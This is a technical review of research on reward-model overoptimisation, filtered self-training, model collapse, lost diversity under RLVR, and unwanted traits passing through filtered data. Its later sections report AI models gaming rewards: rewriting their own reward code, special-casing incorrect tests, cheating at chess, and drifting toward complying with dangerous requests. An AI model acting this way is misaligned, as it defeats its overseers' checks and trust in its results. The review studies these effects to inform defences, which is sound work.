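A reward model is most dangerous where it overrates bad answers, and best-of-n is a good way to find those answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses best-of-n to correct the reward model. At each step of the paper's method, PET, the policy writes 64 answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then lowers the highest-scoring answer's score relative to that of an ordinary answer, while a second term keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons it was originally trained on. An answer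 therefore keeps a high score only if those comparisons support it.

A test of PET on summaries of online posts used a separate language model to judge whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the policy won when the reward model chose the best of n summaries. Without selection, the policy won 25.6%.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
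| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1.84 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 34.2 | 36.8 |

The pessimistic model was better at every n, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6. The ordinary model's results were still improving at n = 128, so there was no decline for pessimism to prevent. PET seems to have made the reward model better at choosing summaries in general, but the test did not include a large enough n to show whether it remains reliable under stronger selection.

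With PPO and no KL penalty, the policy won 7.2% of comparisons after training on the ordinary reward model and 40.8% after training on the pessimistic one. Training on the ordinary model with a KL penalty raised the win rate to 40.2%, so on this task pessimism mostly substituted for the penalty. On film reviews, where Xu and colleagues knew the true reward (the probability of a positive tone), PPO scored 98.3% with the pessimistic model and 91.8% with the ordinary model and a KL penalty.

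### Choosing which answers experts should check

PET uses only existing comparisons. If a developer can afford a few new expert labels, the choice of which answers to label matters. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) consider a judge that is accurate on typical answers but overrates a few rare ones. A random sample of the policy's answers will probably miss the overrated ones, but training against the judge will lead the policy to produce them more often.

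Envelope sampling is designed to find answers that would become common if the policy trained on the current judge. It draws answers from a policy optimised for the judge and gives extra weight to the less probable ones, so that the sample covers many different possible flaws. Experts label this sample, the developer corrects the judge, and the original policy trains on the corrected version. The theory assumes that the judge's scores are fairly close to the true reward, which a developer usually can't verify.

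In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and a judge model scored them for completeness. The judge rewarded notes for listing vital signs such as blood pressure, even invented ones. A stronger model, standing in for doctors, labelled eight notes, and another model used those labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The table shows the results after 128 DPO updates, averaged over three runs.

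| Source of the eight labelled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | True quality (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| The original policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both corrected judges led to notes that the original judge rated as more complete. Of the original policy's notes, 1.6% contained three or more invented signs, so a random sample of eight notes has only a 12% chance of including such a note. Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but true quality rose by only 0.007, so the experiment is better evidence that the method avoids reward hacking than that it improves the notes.

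The other experiment measured the benefit of labels more directly. A model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on randomly sampled answers, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% when the same number of labels came from envelope sampling. Dandapanthula and colleagues allowed only two answers per question and calculated the optimised policy exactly, so ordinary training, with far more possible answers, might need many more labels.

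### Tightening a cutoff on an imperfect score

None of these experiments changed the cutoff between rounds, but they indicate when a stricter one should help. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a higher cutoff always raises the average true reward, though by less than it raises the average score. Under these assumptions, a reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly, which is about how often RAFT's reward model agreed with people, has as much noise as signal, so half of any rise in the average score is a rise in true reward. Keeping the top 10% of answers instead of the top half then raises the average true reward from 0.56 to 1.24 standard deviations above the starting policy's average.

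Rare exploits have the opposite effect. Suppose that 1% of the policy's answers exploit a flaw in the reward model and outscore all the others. They make up 2% of the training set if the filter keeps the top half, 10% if it keeps the top tenth, and 50% if it keeps the top fiftieth.

Over several rounds, the type of filter matters as much as its strictness. In the ideal case, a filter that keeps the top half of each fresh batch doubles the exploits' share each round, from 1% to 64% in six rounds. A fixed cutoff at the original median leaves the share at 2%, because every answer passes after the first round. A reward model's average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, since exploits make up only 1% of answers at the start.

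When samples are scored by how often the policy's own answers agree, even a very high cutoff can stop filtering. A collapsed policy gives the same answer almost every time on nearly every problem, so almost everything passes. Selecting problems by the size of the majority is safer if the votes come from the original model.

A developer with an external reward model can test a higher cutoff before using it by having experts label answers that would pass. If the next cutoff keeps the top 2% of answers, 20 labelled answers from that group would include about ten exploits, while 20 drawn at random from all the policy's answers would include none 82% of the time. If the labels reveal a flaw, Wolf and colleagues' results support adding the labels to the reward model's earlier training data, retraining the reward model and restarting from the original policy before raising the cutoff.

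## Measurements of collapse and lost diversity over rounds

A model that trains on its own outputs can lose variety in two ways. If the outputs aren't filtered, each round copies the sampling errors of the round before, and the text gets worse. A filter that works as intended improves the answers, but the policy may settle on fewer ways of reaching them. Researchers have called both problems collapse, although their remedies are partly different.

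### Training without a filter

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. This model generated a continuation for every 64-token passage, the next model trained only on those continuations, and so on. Training on real text lowered perplexity on real articles from 115 to 34, where lower is better. They describe the later loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means a rise of that size, given the starting value of 34. The ninth model in the chain responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

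Rare text disappears first because a finite sample can miss it. A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a thousand samples, and a model that fits those samples exactly will never write it again. When each round kept a random 10% of the real data, the models got only slightly worse. That run also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping real data.

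In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers usually add new data to the old instead of replacing it. They trained small models on simple children's stories, starting each round with an untrained model. The table shows the loss on test stories (lower is better).

| Model and sampling temperature | Round 1 | Round 4, data accumulated | Round 4, data replaced | Round 10, data replaced |
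| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (9M), 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2 (9M), 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama-2 (126M), 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Accumulated datasets are larger, but size explains only part of the difference. When the replacement data grew at the same rate, the first model's loss still rose to 2.18 by round 4. The low temperature did far more damage, because it makes rare text even rarer. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so probably sped up the collapse too.

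Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the error for linear regression. If each round replaces the data with a new set of the same size, the error after n rounds is n times the first round's error. If each replacement set is larger than the last, the multiple is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. If each round adds new data and keeps the old, the multiple is 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n². After ten rounds these multiples are 10, 2.9 and 1.5, and the last stays below 1.65 for any number of rounds.

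Later proofs also show that enough real data keeps an unfiltered loop stable. The amount needed depends on the model and the assumptions, and accumulation doesn't always stop the decline completely. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses became rarer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, avoid an ever-growing dataset by discarding the least realistic synthetic images. Their filter is a classifier trained on an image generator's internal representations of real images, so it still depends on real data. On several image datasets, it outperformed the existing remedies they tested.

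### Filtering by the entropy rate of text

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tested a filter for training loops that have no human data to add. The filter measures how much a document repeats itself. At each word, it finds the shortest phrase starting there that hasn't already occurred in the document. It then estimates the entropy rate, in bits per word, by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the document's length in words by the average length of these phrases. For a 1,500-word document, an average of five words gives 2.1 bits and an average of ten gives 1.1.

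Mitchell ran three chains of six rounds. In each round, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 80 documents on 40 fixed topics and trained on half of them. Mitchell selected the training documents at random in one chain and by highest entropy rate in another. Selection in the third chain used the model's own log-probabilities to find the documents in which its next-token predictions were most uncertain. The table describes the documents written after six rounds, with percentages relative to random selection.

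| Filter | Entropy rate (bits per word) | Distinct three-word phrases | Vocabulary | Repeated four-word phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| Log-probability | 1.16 | +7% | +4% | −3% |
| Entropy rate | 1.43 | +42% | +30% | −19% |

None of the three percentage changes for the log-probability filter was statistically significant. After one round of training, the model was about equally uncertain on every document (the standard deviation fell from 2.17 to 0.13), so the filter selected almost at random.

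The entropy-rate filter slowed the collapse but didn't stop it. The documents it chose for the first round averaged 3.98 bits, but only 1.43 remained at the end. It also didn't protect other abilities. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 72.9% to about 65% in all three chains. The significance tests compare documents from one chain per filter, so they don't account for variation between training runs. However, a repeat with a smaller Llama model gave the same ranking.

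The entropy rate works less well when a model repeatedly rephrases existing texts. Its average still falls from round to round, in step with the log-probability measure. But within a round the two measures rank the documents in unrelated orders, so Mitchell considers the entropy rate unsuitable for choosing which documents to keep. It also can't detect a policy that writes the same richly worded text every time, because it measures repetition only within each document.

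### Measuring variety among correct answers

Checking answers keeps out most bad text, but the policy can still narrow to a smaller range of outputs. Ferbach and colleagues proved that selection narrows the outputs to those with the highest reward. If the reward is simply right or wrong, all correct solutions share the highest reward, so they all remain. Whether real training also preserves them has to be measured, and each of the usual measures misses something.

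| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct phrases or equations | Differences in wording or calculation | Rewording counts as variety even if the method is the same |
| Embedding distance | Differences in meaning, as a language model represents them | Two different proofs of one fact may look alike |
| Entropy | How evenly the policy spreads its probability | Random mistakes raise it as much as new methods do |
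| Pass@k at large k | Whether any of many attempts succeeds | Lucky guesses count, and lost methods don't show if one remains |

Guessing is a particular problem in mathematics. Answers to AIME competition problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound derivation for five of six such problems before reinforcement learning and four of six afterwards. The model had therefore solved most of these problems by reasoning at least once, but each sample had only six problems.

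### Rising accuracy with falling variety

*Progress or Regress?* (2024) applied several measures to the same training runs. Wu, Li and Liu trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on everyday knowledge, mathematics and programming. After an initial round of training on the datasets' own answers, they sampled 50 answers per problem in each round and checked which were correct. One method fine-tuned on the correct answers, another used DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, and a third alternated between the two.

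On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 61.8% after the initial round. Its best later scores were 68.9% with fine-tuning, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with alternation. Gains generally levelled off or reversed after four or five rounds, much as ReST-EM's gains flattened. Meanwhile, the answers became less varied in wording, meaning and equations. Wu and colleagues call this combination self-improvement reversal.

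They then gave the models trained on GSM8K a set of algebra problems from MATH, sorted into five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell over the rounds with fine-tuning and with alternation, but rose with DPO. Wu and colleagues argue that DPO raised overall accuracy but made the models worse at harder problems. Their evidence is that the relative gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened, but this can happen without accuracy falling at any level. For example, if accuracy rises from 50% to 60% on the easiest level and stays at 10% on the hardest, the relative gap widens from 80% to 83%.

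They also found that the model from the initial round could solve, within 64 attempts, nearly all the problems that a model answered correctly only after the later rounds. For mathematics and programming, this suggests that the later rounds mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The evidence is weak for the everyday-knowledge questions, which have five choices each, because 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right choice.

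### Why likely answers gain the most

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that training favours correct answers that were already likely. Their model is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which only sampled correct answers earn a reward.

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions. The policy writes the common one, X, 30% of the time and the rare one, Y, 1% of the time. The other 69% of its answers are wrong. In a batch of eight answers, X appears 94% of the time and Y only 8% of the time. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. With a penalty strength of 1, the outcome depends on which solutions appear:

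| Correct solutions in the batch | Chance | New probability of X | New probability of Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X only | 87% | 54% | 0.7% |
| Both | 7% | 53% | 1.8% |
| Y only | 0.6% | 29% | 2.7% |
| Neither | 5% | 30% | 1.0% |

Although Y is correct, it falls from 1% to about 0.8% on average over all possible batches. A correct solution that is not in the sample becomes less common, just as a wrong answer would. This resembles the loss of rare text in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, but here the filter also pushes the model toward whichever correct solutions the batch happened to include.

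Gai and colleagues also describe a reinforcement bias, which gives the more common solution most of the new probability. If both solutions appear, X gains 23 percentage points and Y gains less than one. But both become 1.8 times as probable, so X remains 30 times as common as Y. In this example, Y becomes rarer relative to X only because of incomplete samples.

Their remedy gives a larger reward to answers that were unlikely under the original policy, but only if they are correct. It improved both single-try accuracy and pass@k across the models and tasks they tested, with gains of up to 6.7% on AIME 2024.

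### Does training widen what a model can solve?

Most of the evidence on collapse and lost diversity comes from online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model's answers are checked. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as attempts increased. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

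Yue and colleagues tracked one run over time and found that accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. They conclude that the training sharpens existing abilities without adding new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern in 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though it averaged 23.5% on a single attempt. The paper also reports that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself.

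Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1−p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 256, this factor is 198 at p = 0.1%, 20 at p = 1% and practically zero at p = 12.5%. Training on problems that the policy already solves 12.5% of the time therefore can't raise pass@256, but it can still crowd out rare solutions.

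They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through MATH. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks.

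That result doesn't apply to filtered imitation, which gets no training data from a prompt when all eight answers are wrong. The result also seems to conflict with Xiong and colleagues' finding that dropping such prompts gave the Reinforce algorithm its largest improvement. The two results are compatible if these prompts help pass@256 but hurt accuracy on the first attempt.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that both sides describe stages of one process. Early training strengthens options that already work fairly well. Once these are close to certain, their probabilities stop growing, and a better option that the policy occasionally samples can overtake them. Training that stops before this happens would look like pure narrowing. But Chen and colleagues' pass@256 was still falling after 20 passes, so longer training doesn't reliably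 reach the later stage.

The clearest reports of widening come from special tasks or involve outside help. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a vision-language model to navigate mazes. The original model never solved mazes with several turns, even with up to 512 attempts, while the trained model succeeded about 10% of the time on mazes with two turns.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in three rounds. Each round began with a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the policy's ability. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the original models couldn't solve in 256 attempts, but they failed on 38 that the original models could solve.

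This result doesn't show that selection alone can widen a policy's abilities, because the teacher supplied new material. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15.2% of the MATH problems on its first attempt, against 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so part of the gain may come from answers that were better formatted or no longer cut short.

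Much of the disagreement depends on the choice of k. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.01% to 10%, the original model has a pass@256 of 2.5% and a pass@100,000 of nearly 100%. The improvement therefore looks like a new ability at k = 256 and like sharpening at k = 100,000. For a filtered loop, the relevant k is the number of answers the next round draws per prompt. With 64 answers, the original model would find a correct one less than 1% of the time, so for the loop's purposes, training has made the problem newly solvable.

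### Remedies in the schedule and in the data

A looser cutoff can preserve variety when scores are graded, but not when answers are only marked right or wrong, because every additional answer it would accept is wrong. Capping the number of answers per prompt spreads training across more problems, but if the correct answers are picked at random, method X is still chosen 30 times as often as method Y. To protect Y, the developer would have to limit the number of answers per method, for instance by comparing the equations they use.

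Drawing more answers makes rare solutions more likely to appear. The rare solution Y appears in 8% of batches of eight, 28% of batches of 32 and 47% of batches of 64. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the original model still scored higher at large k. A weak KL penalty left accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

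Raising the temperature after training did little. When Yue and colleagues raised it enough to match the trained model's entropy to the original model's, the trained model's pass@k was still lower. Sampling more varied answers during training looks more promising, since B-STaR's pass@32 kept rising while its search mostly raised the temperature. The benefit probably depends on the task. Gai and colleagues found that a general bonus for unlikely answers helped on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on MATH problems, which have fewer.

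Stopping early may be the schedule change with the smallest downside. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, stopping after the fifth pass would have preserved 4.6 points of pass@256 but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

None of these settings can recover a solution that the policy has stopped producing, but stored data can. Which data to train on depends on whether the outputs are getting better or worse. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' unfiltered loop, the oldest data were the best, so keeping them helped. In I-SHEEP, where the model scored its own answers, training on data from all three rounds worked less well than training on only the latest. An answer key makes old samples safer to reuse, because a correct answer from the first round is still correct, though early rounds contain more lucky guesses.

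Earlier samples can preserve only behaviour the policy once had. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions that reasoned forward from the givens, backward from the goal, or with a mixture of both, and then applied reinforcement learning. The forward-only and backward-only models levelled off at about 60% and 50% accuracy on harder problems. The model trained on both did better by learning, during reinforcement learning, which of the strategies from its fine-tuning data suited each type of problem.

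## Tests of whether unwanted traits pass through the filter

A filter can reject an answer only for flaws that affect its score. In several experiments, every answer in the training set passed the filter, but the model still acquired an unwanted trait, such as cheating on tests or complying with dangerous requests.

### Training on tasks that reward cheating

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues used expert iteration to train a model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. An early task rewarded agreeing with the user's opinions, and a later one rewarded falsifying a checklist. The researchers then tested the model on a task they had left out of training. Given access to a mock copy of its own training code, the model sometimes rewrote the code that set its reward.

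McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the series of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and found reward tampering hard to produce. For each task, they kept the answers that reached a cutoff, such as 0.9 on a sycophancy scale from 0 to 1, and fine-tuned the latest model on them. Two of the three runs ended after the second task because fewer than ten answers to the third task reached the cutoff. The other run completed the series, and its model never tampered with its reward. When the model could see its reward and try each training answer up to five times, it tampered in two of three runs, but very rarely. The difference could be due to chance, since the study used one small model and three runs per method.

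The score in these tasks rewarded the unwanted behaviour, so raising the cutoff in the sycophancy task would have selected answers that were more sycophantic. The problem is harder to spot when the kept answers look harmless.

### Number sequences that carry a preference

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can pass through a filter. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt (instructions that precede a conversation) saying that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then trained a "student", the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining replies, after which it often named owls as its favourite animal. The preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base model.

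The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training updated all the weights, the student named cats 3% of the time. When training updated only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a small add-on that can change each weight matrix in just one direction, the student named cats 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, updating all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. These figures are closer to a maximum than to a typical result, because Feng and colleagues reported each set-up at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference.

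Other studies found the effect fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on data from a teacher that favored wolves. The student named wolves 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models.

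In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on traits that matter more than harmless animal preferences. Each student started from the same model as its teacher.

| Trait of the teacher | Filtered training data | Student | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts letters accurately | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 44.1% correct | 26.6% after training on an ordinary model's answers |
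| Replies in French if the prompt contains a female name | 4.5 million number sequences | 17.0% in French at best | 0.0% without a female name |
| Cheats at a chess game it can't win fairly | 100,000 number sequences | cheats in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training, at most 7.3% in controls |

The controls for the chess experiment, which were trained on numbers from an unmodified model or from models with random changes to their internal activations, showed that training on numbers doesn't by itself cause cheating. However, the chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens at each position, which reveal far more than the numbers it wrote. Ordinary filtered training uses only the written text, as did the other two experiments in the table. In the French experiment, learning from text took 50 times as many sequences as learning from probabilities.

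### Correct code with the wrong reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), the filter removed every instance of the unwanted behaviour, but the reasoning behind the kept answers still contained hints of it. GPT-4o-mini worked on programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special code for the incorrect one, and the model wrote such code in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected those that solved the problem honestly, and checked the results with a judge model and by hand. The final training set had 146 examples.

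They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, with and without the original system prompt. Training with the prompt reduced cheating on new problems of the same kind. Training without it raised cheating significantly above the untrained model's rate, even though both runs trained on the same answers.

The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the code. The model mentioned the tests in about 50% of the examples and said it intended to pass them in 32%. In one example, it planned to return the wrong number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, then wrote a correct program. Without the system prompt, nothing in the training data explained this focus on the tests, so the model learned it as a general habit.

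The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples to test whether a hidden signal like the one in the number sequences was responsible. In every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it, which suggests that the visible reasoning caused at least part of the effect. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often before training, cheated less afterwards under both methods. The researchers didn't train on the code alone, which would have tested the role of the reasoning more directly.

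### Safe answers over repeated rounds

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a loop in which the model is its own teacher. The teacher sees a short cue, such as "Excellent", alongside the prompt. The student learns to match the teacher's word probabilities without seeing the cue, then becomes the teacher for the next step. The models initially gave safe answers to all 20 dangerous requests used for training.

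The table shows the percentage of dangerous requests each model complied with on SORRY-Bench, a safety test with different questions. In these runs, the teacher wrote the training answers and the cue was "Excellent".

| Training prompts | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 31 | 26 |
| Dangerous requests | 97 | 94 |
| Harmless prompts predicted to do the most damage | 83 | 70 |
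| Harmless prompts predicted to do the least damage | 28 | 55 |

The researchers predicted the damage by scoring each prompt on whether training on it would push the model toward complying with dangerous requests. As a control, they trained on the lowest-scoring prompts. This protected Qwen3 but not Phi-4, whose compliance still doubled, so the score isn't a reliable filter. Harmless prompts picked at random had caused no misalignment in preliminary tests.

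Repetition seems to be essential. Compliance didn't rise when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the original 20 safe answers, or when they kept the original model as the teacher throughout. They suggest that the cue slightly shifts the first few words of an answer and that each step builds on the previous shift. As a hypothetical example, if a model starts out complying with a request 5% of the time and the cue multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.2, an unchanging teacher can raise the rate only to 6%. If the shift compounds for 20 rounds, the rate reaches 67%.

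This experiment had no filter on the answers. A safety check would have begun to reject answers to dangerous requests once the model started to comply. It might never have rejected answers to harmless prompts, but nobody has tested this. The controls also didn't include plain fine-tuning on fresh answers in every round, which is how most filtered loops work. The reported results are a worst case, because they come from the point in training when each model was most compliant on a separate set of questions.

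All four set-ups are also artificial in other ways. Denison and colleagues used tasks designed to be gamed, and Cloud and colleagues deliberately gave the teacher its trait. The researchers who trained the reward hacker say that their mechanism is "almost certainly not" why the most advanced models cheat today. Dubiński and colleagues say their results prove that such transfer is possible but don't estimate how often it happens. They add that real training sets are larger and more varied and may contain text related to the trait, which could strengthen the transfer.

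### Why a stricter cutoff may not help

Raising a cutoff removes a trait only if answers with that trait score worse than others. Suppose 30% of correct programs include reasoning about how to satisfy the tests at any cost, and the score depends only on the code. About 30% of the kept programs will include that reasoning, whether the filter keeps the top half or the top tenth. If the reasoning helps the model write code that passes weak tests, the share will rise. When the only labels are "hack" and "not a hack", as in the reward hacker experiment, there is no stricter cutoff to choose.

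A stricter filter may weaken a trait by leaving less data, since Feng and colleagues found that transfer grows with the number of different examples. A developer who draws more samples to replace the rejected ones loses this benefit.

Selection can even introduce a trait that wasn't in the data. Logit-linear selection, one of the methods that Feng and colleagues tested, starts with an existing set of preferred and rejected answers. It scores each pair by how much a system prompt such as "You really love owls" makes a model favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. If the preferred answer is twice as probable as the rejected one without the prompt and three times as probable with it, the pair scores log 3 − log 2, or 0.41. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can make a model favour owls, although nobody wrote the answers with owls in mind. Similarly, a judge model with an unnoticed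 preference could pass it on through the samples it selects, and a higher cutoff could make this worse.

### Changing the score, the prompt or the base model

The reward hacker experiment's researchers proposed scoring the reasoning as well as the answer, but didn't test this. One of them predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. A filter that scores reasoning may teach the model to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. It also can't help with number sequences, which contain no reasoning to score.

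There is more evidence for changing the training prompt. In the reward hacker experiment, keeping the original prompt was enough to reverse the effect. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, the model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then is trained on those answers as though the prompt had permitted it. This reduced gaming in four settings, including writing code to pass incorrect tests and flattering the user. However, it can slow learning. In an online discussion of the method, the researchers acknowledge that it gave a lower true reward than standard training in one comparison that used a strong monitor.

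A related method, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found, over four or five reinforcement learning runs per setting, that learning to hack rewards made a model more misaligned in general and that inoculation reduced this. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes the protection against reward hacking itself as only partial. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), prompts that mentioned "malice" almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" worked less well. The instruction "You write secure code" could still bring the misalignment back.

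Using a different base model for the student blocks some transfer. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, its accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. But the reward hacker data affected several models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that traits introduced by logit-linear selection also pass between different models. Changing the base model therefore seems most useful when the text contains no trace of the trait.

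It is also a poor fit for self-training, where teacher and student always share a starting point. Restarting from the original model in every round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, wouldn't prevent this kind of transfer.

### Auditing the trained model

Feng and colleagues trained models on the same 25,800 sequences and found a cat preference of 3% or 87%, depending on the training method. Inspecting the sequences alone could not have predicted this, so a developer needs to audit the trained model as well as filter the samples before training.

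A developer can still look for warning signs in the dataset as a whole. Hu and colleagues search for a system prompt that makes the data more probable. They first optimise a string of numerical inputs in place of the prompt's words, then have the same model put it into words. On number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. The method sometimes identified the trait even when ordinary training on the data didn't transfer it, so a positive result doesn't prove that the data would do harm. Each dataset came from a single teacher with one simple trait, which probably makes the search easier than it would be on mixed data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, see promise in auditing the gradients, the weight changes that the data would cause.

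An audit of the trained model can miss an unwanted trait if it uses the wrong tests or prompts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' models became far more likely to answer dangerous requests while their scores on GSM8K and IFEval held steady. Some of the students in Feng and colleagues' experiments answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. The French-speaking students would have passed any test whose prompts contained no female name. Nief and colleagues' results suggest testing with the system prompt used in training as well as with others.

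None of these studies tested whether auditing the model after every round, and reverting to an earlier version when it fails, would stop a trait from building up. An audit for a common behaviour needn't be large. If a model's compliance rose from 31% to 40%, SORRY-Bench's 440 questions would usually reveal it, since the difference is nearly three standard errors. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300 random tests, so an audit for rare behaviour needs many more tests or prompts designed to provoke it.

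## What model developers report doing

Some developers publish how they filter their models' outputs. These accounts show which rules work well enough to use at scale, but not which works best. Developers usually change the prompts, reward model and data mix along with the filtering rule, seldom train a second large model for comparison, and choose what to disclose. Lambert describes cutting-edge research in this field as often hidden within large companies, so the published methods may differ from what the leading developers now use.

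Meta described its filters in *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| Model | Answers kept | Answers per prompt | Rounds | Data carried over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | highest reward | not stated | 5 | at first none, later the best answers from all earlier rounds |
| Llama 3 | highest reward, then a quality filter | usually 10 to 30 | 6 | all human comparisons, for the reward model |
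| DeepSeek-R1 | correct and readable | "multiple" | 1, between two reinforcement learning stages | parts of an older model's fine-tuning data |

Meta does not describe a schedule for a reward cutoff in either case, though it adjusted other settings. Best-of-n automatically raises the standard for selected samples as the policy improves.

### Llama 2 and the lost rhymes

Meta generated candidate answers with only the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the answers selected from that set. It collected new human comparisons every week and used them to train better reward models for later versions. Meta used only best-of-n until the fourth version, after which it added PPO on top.

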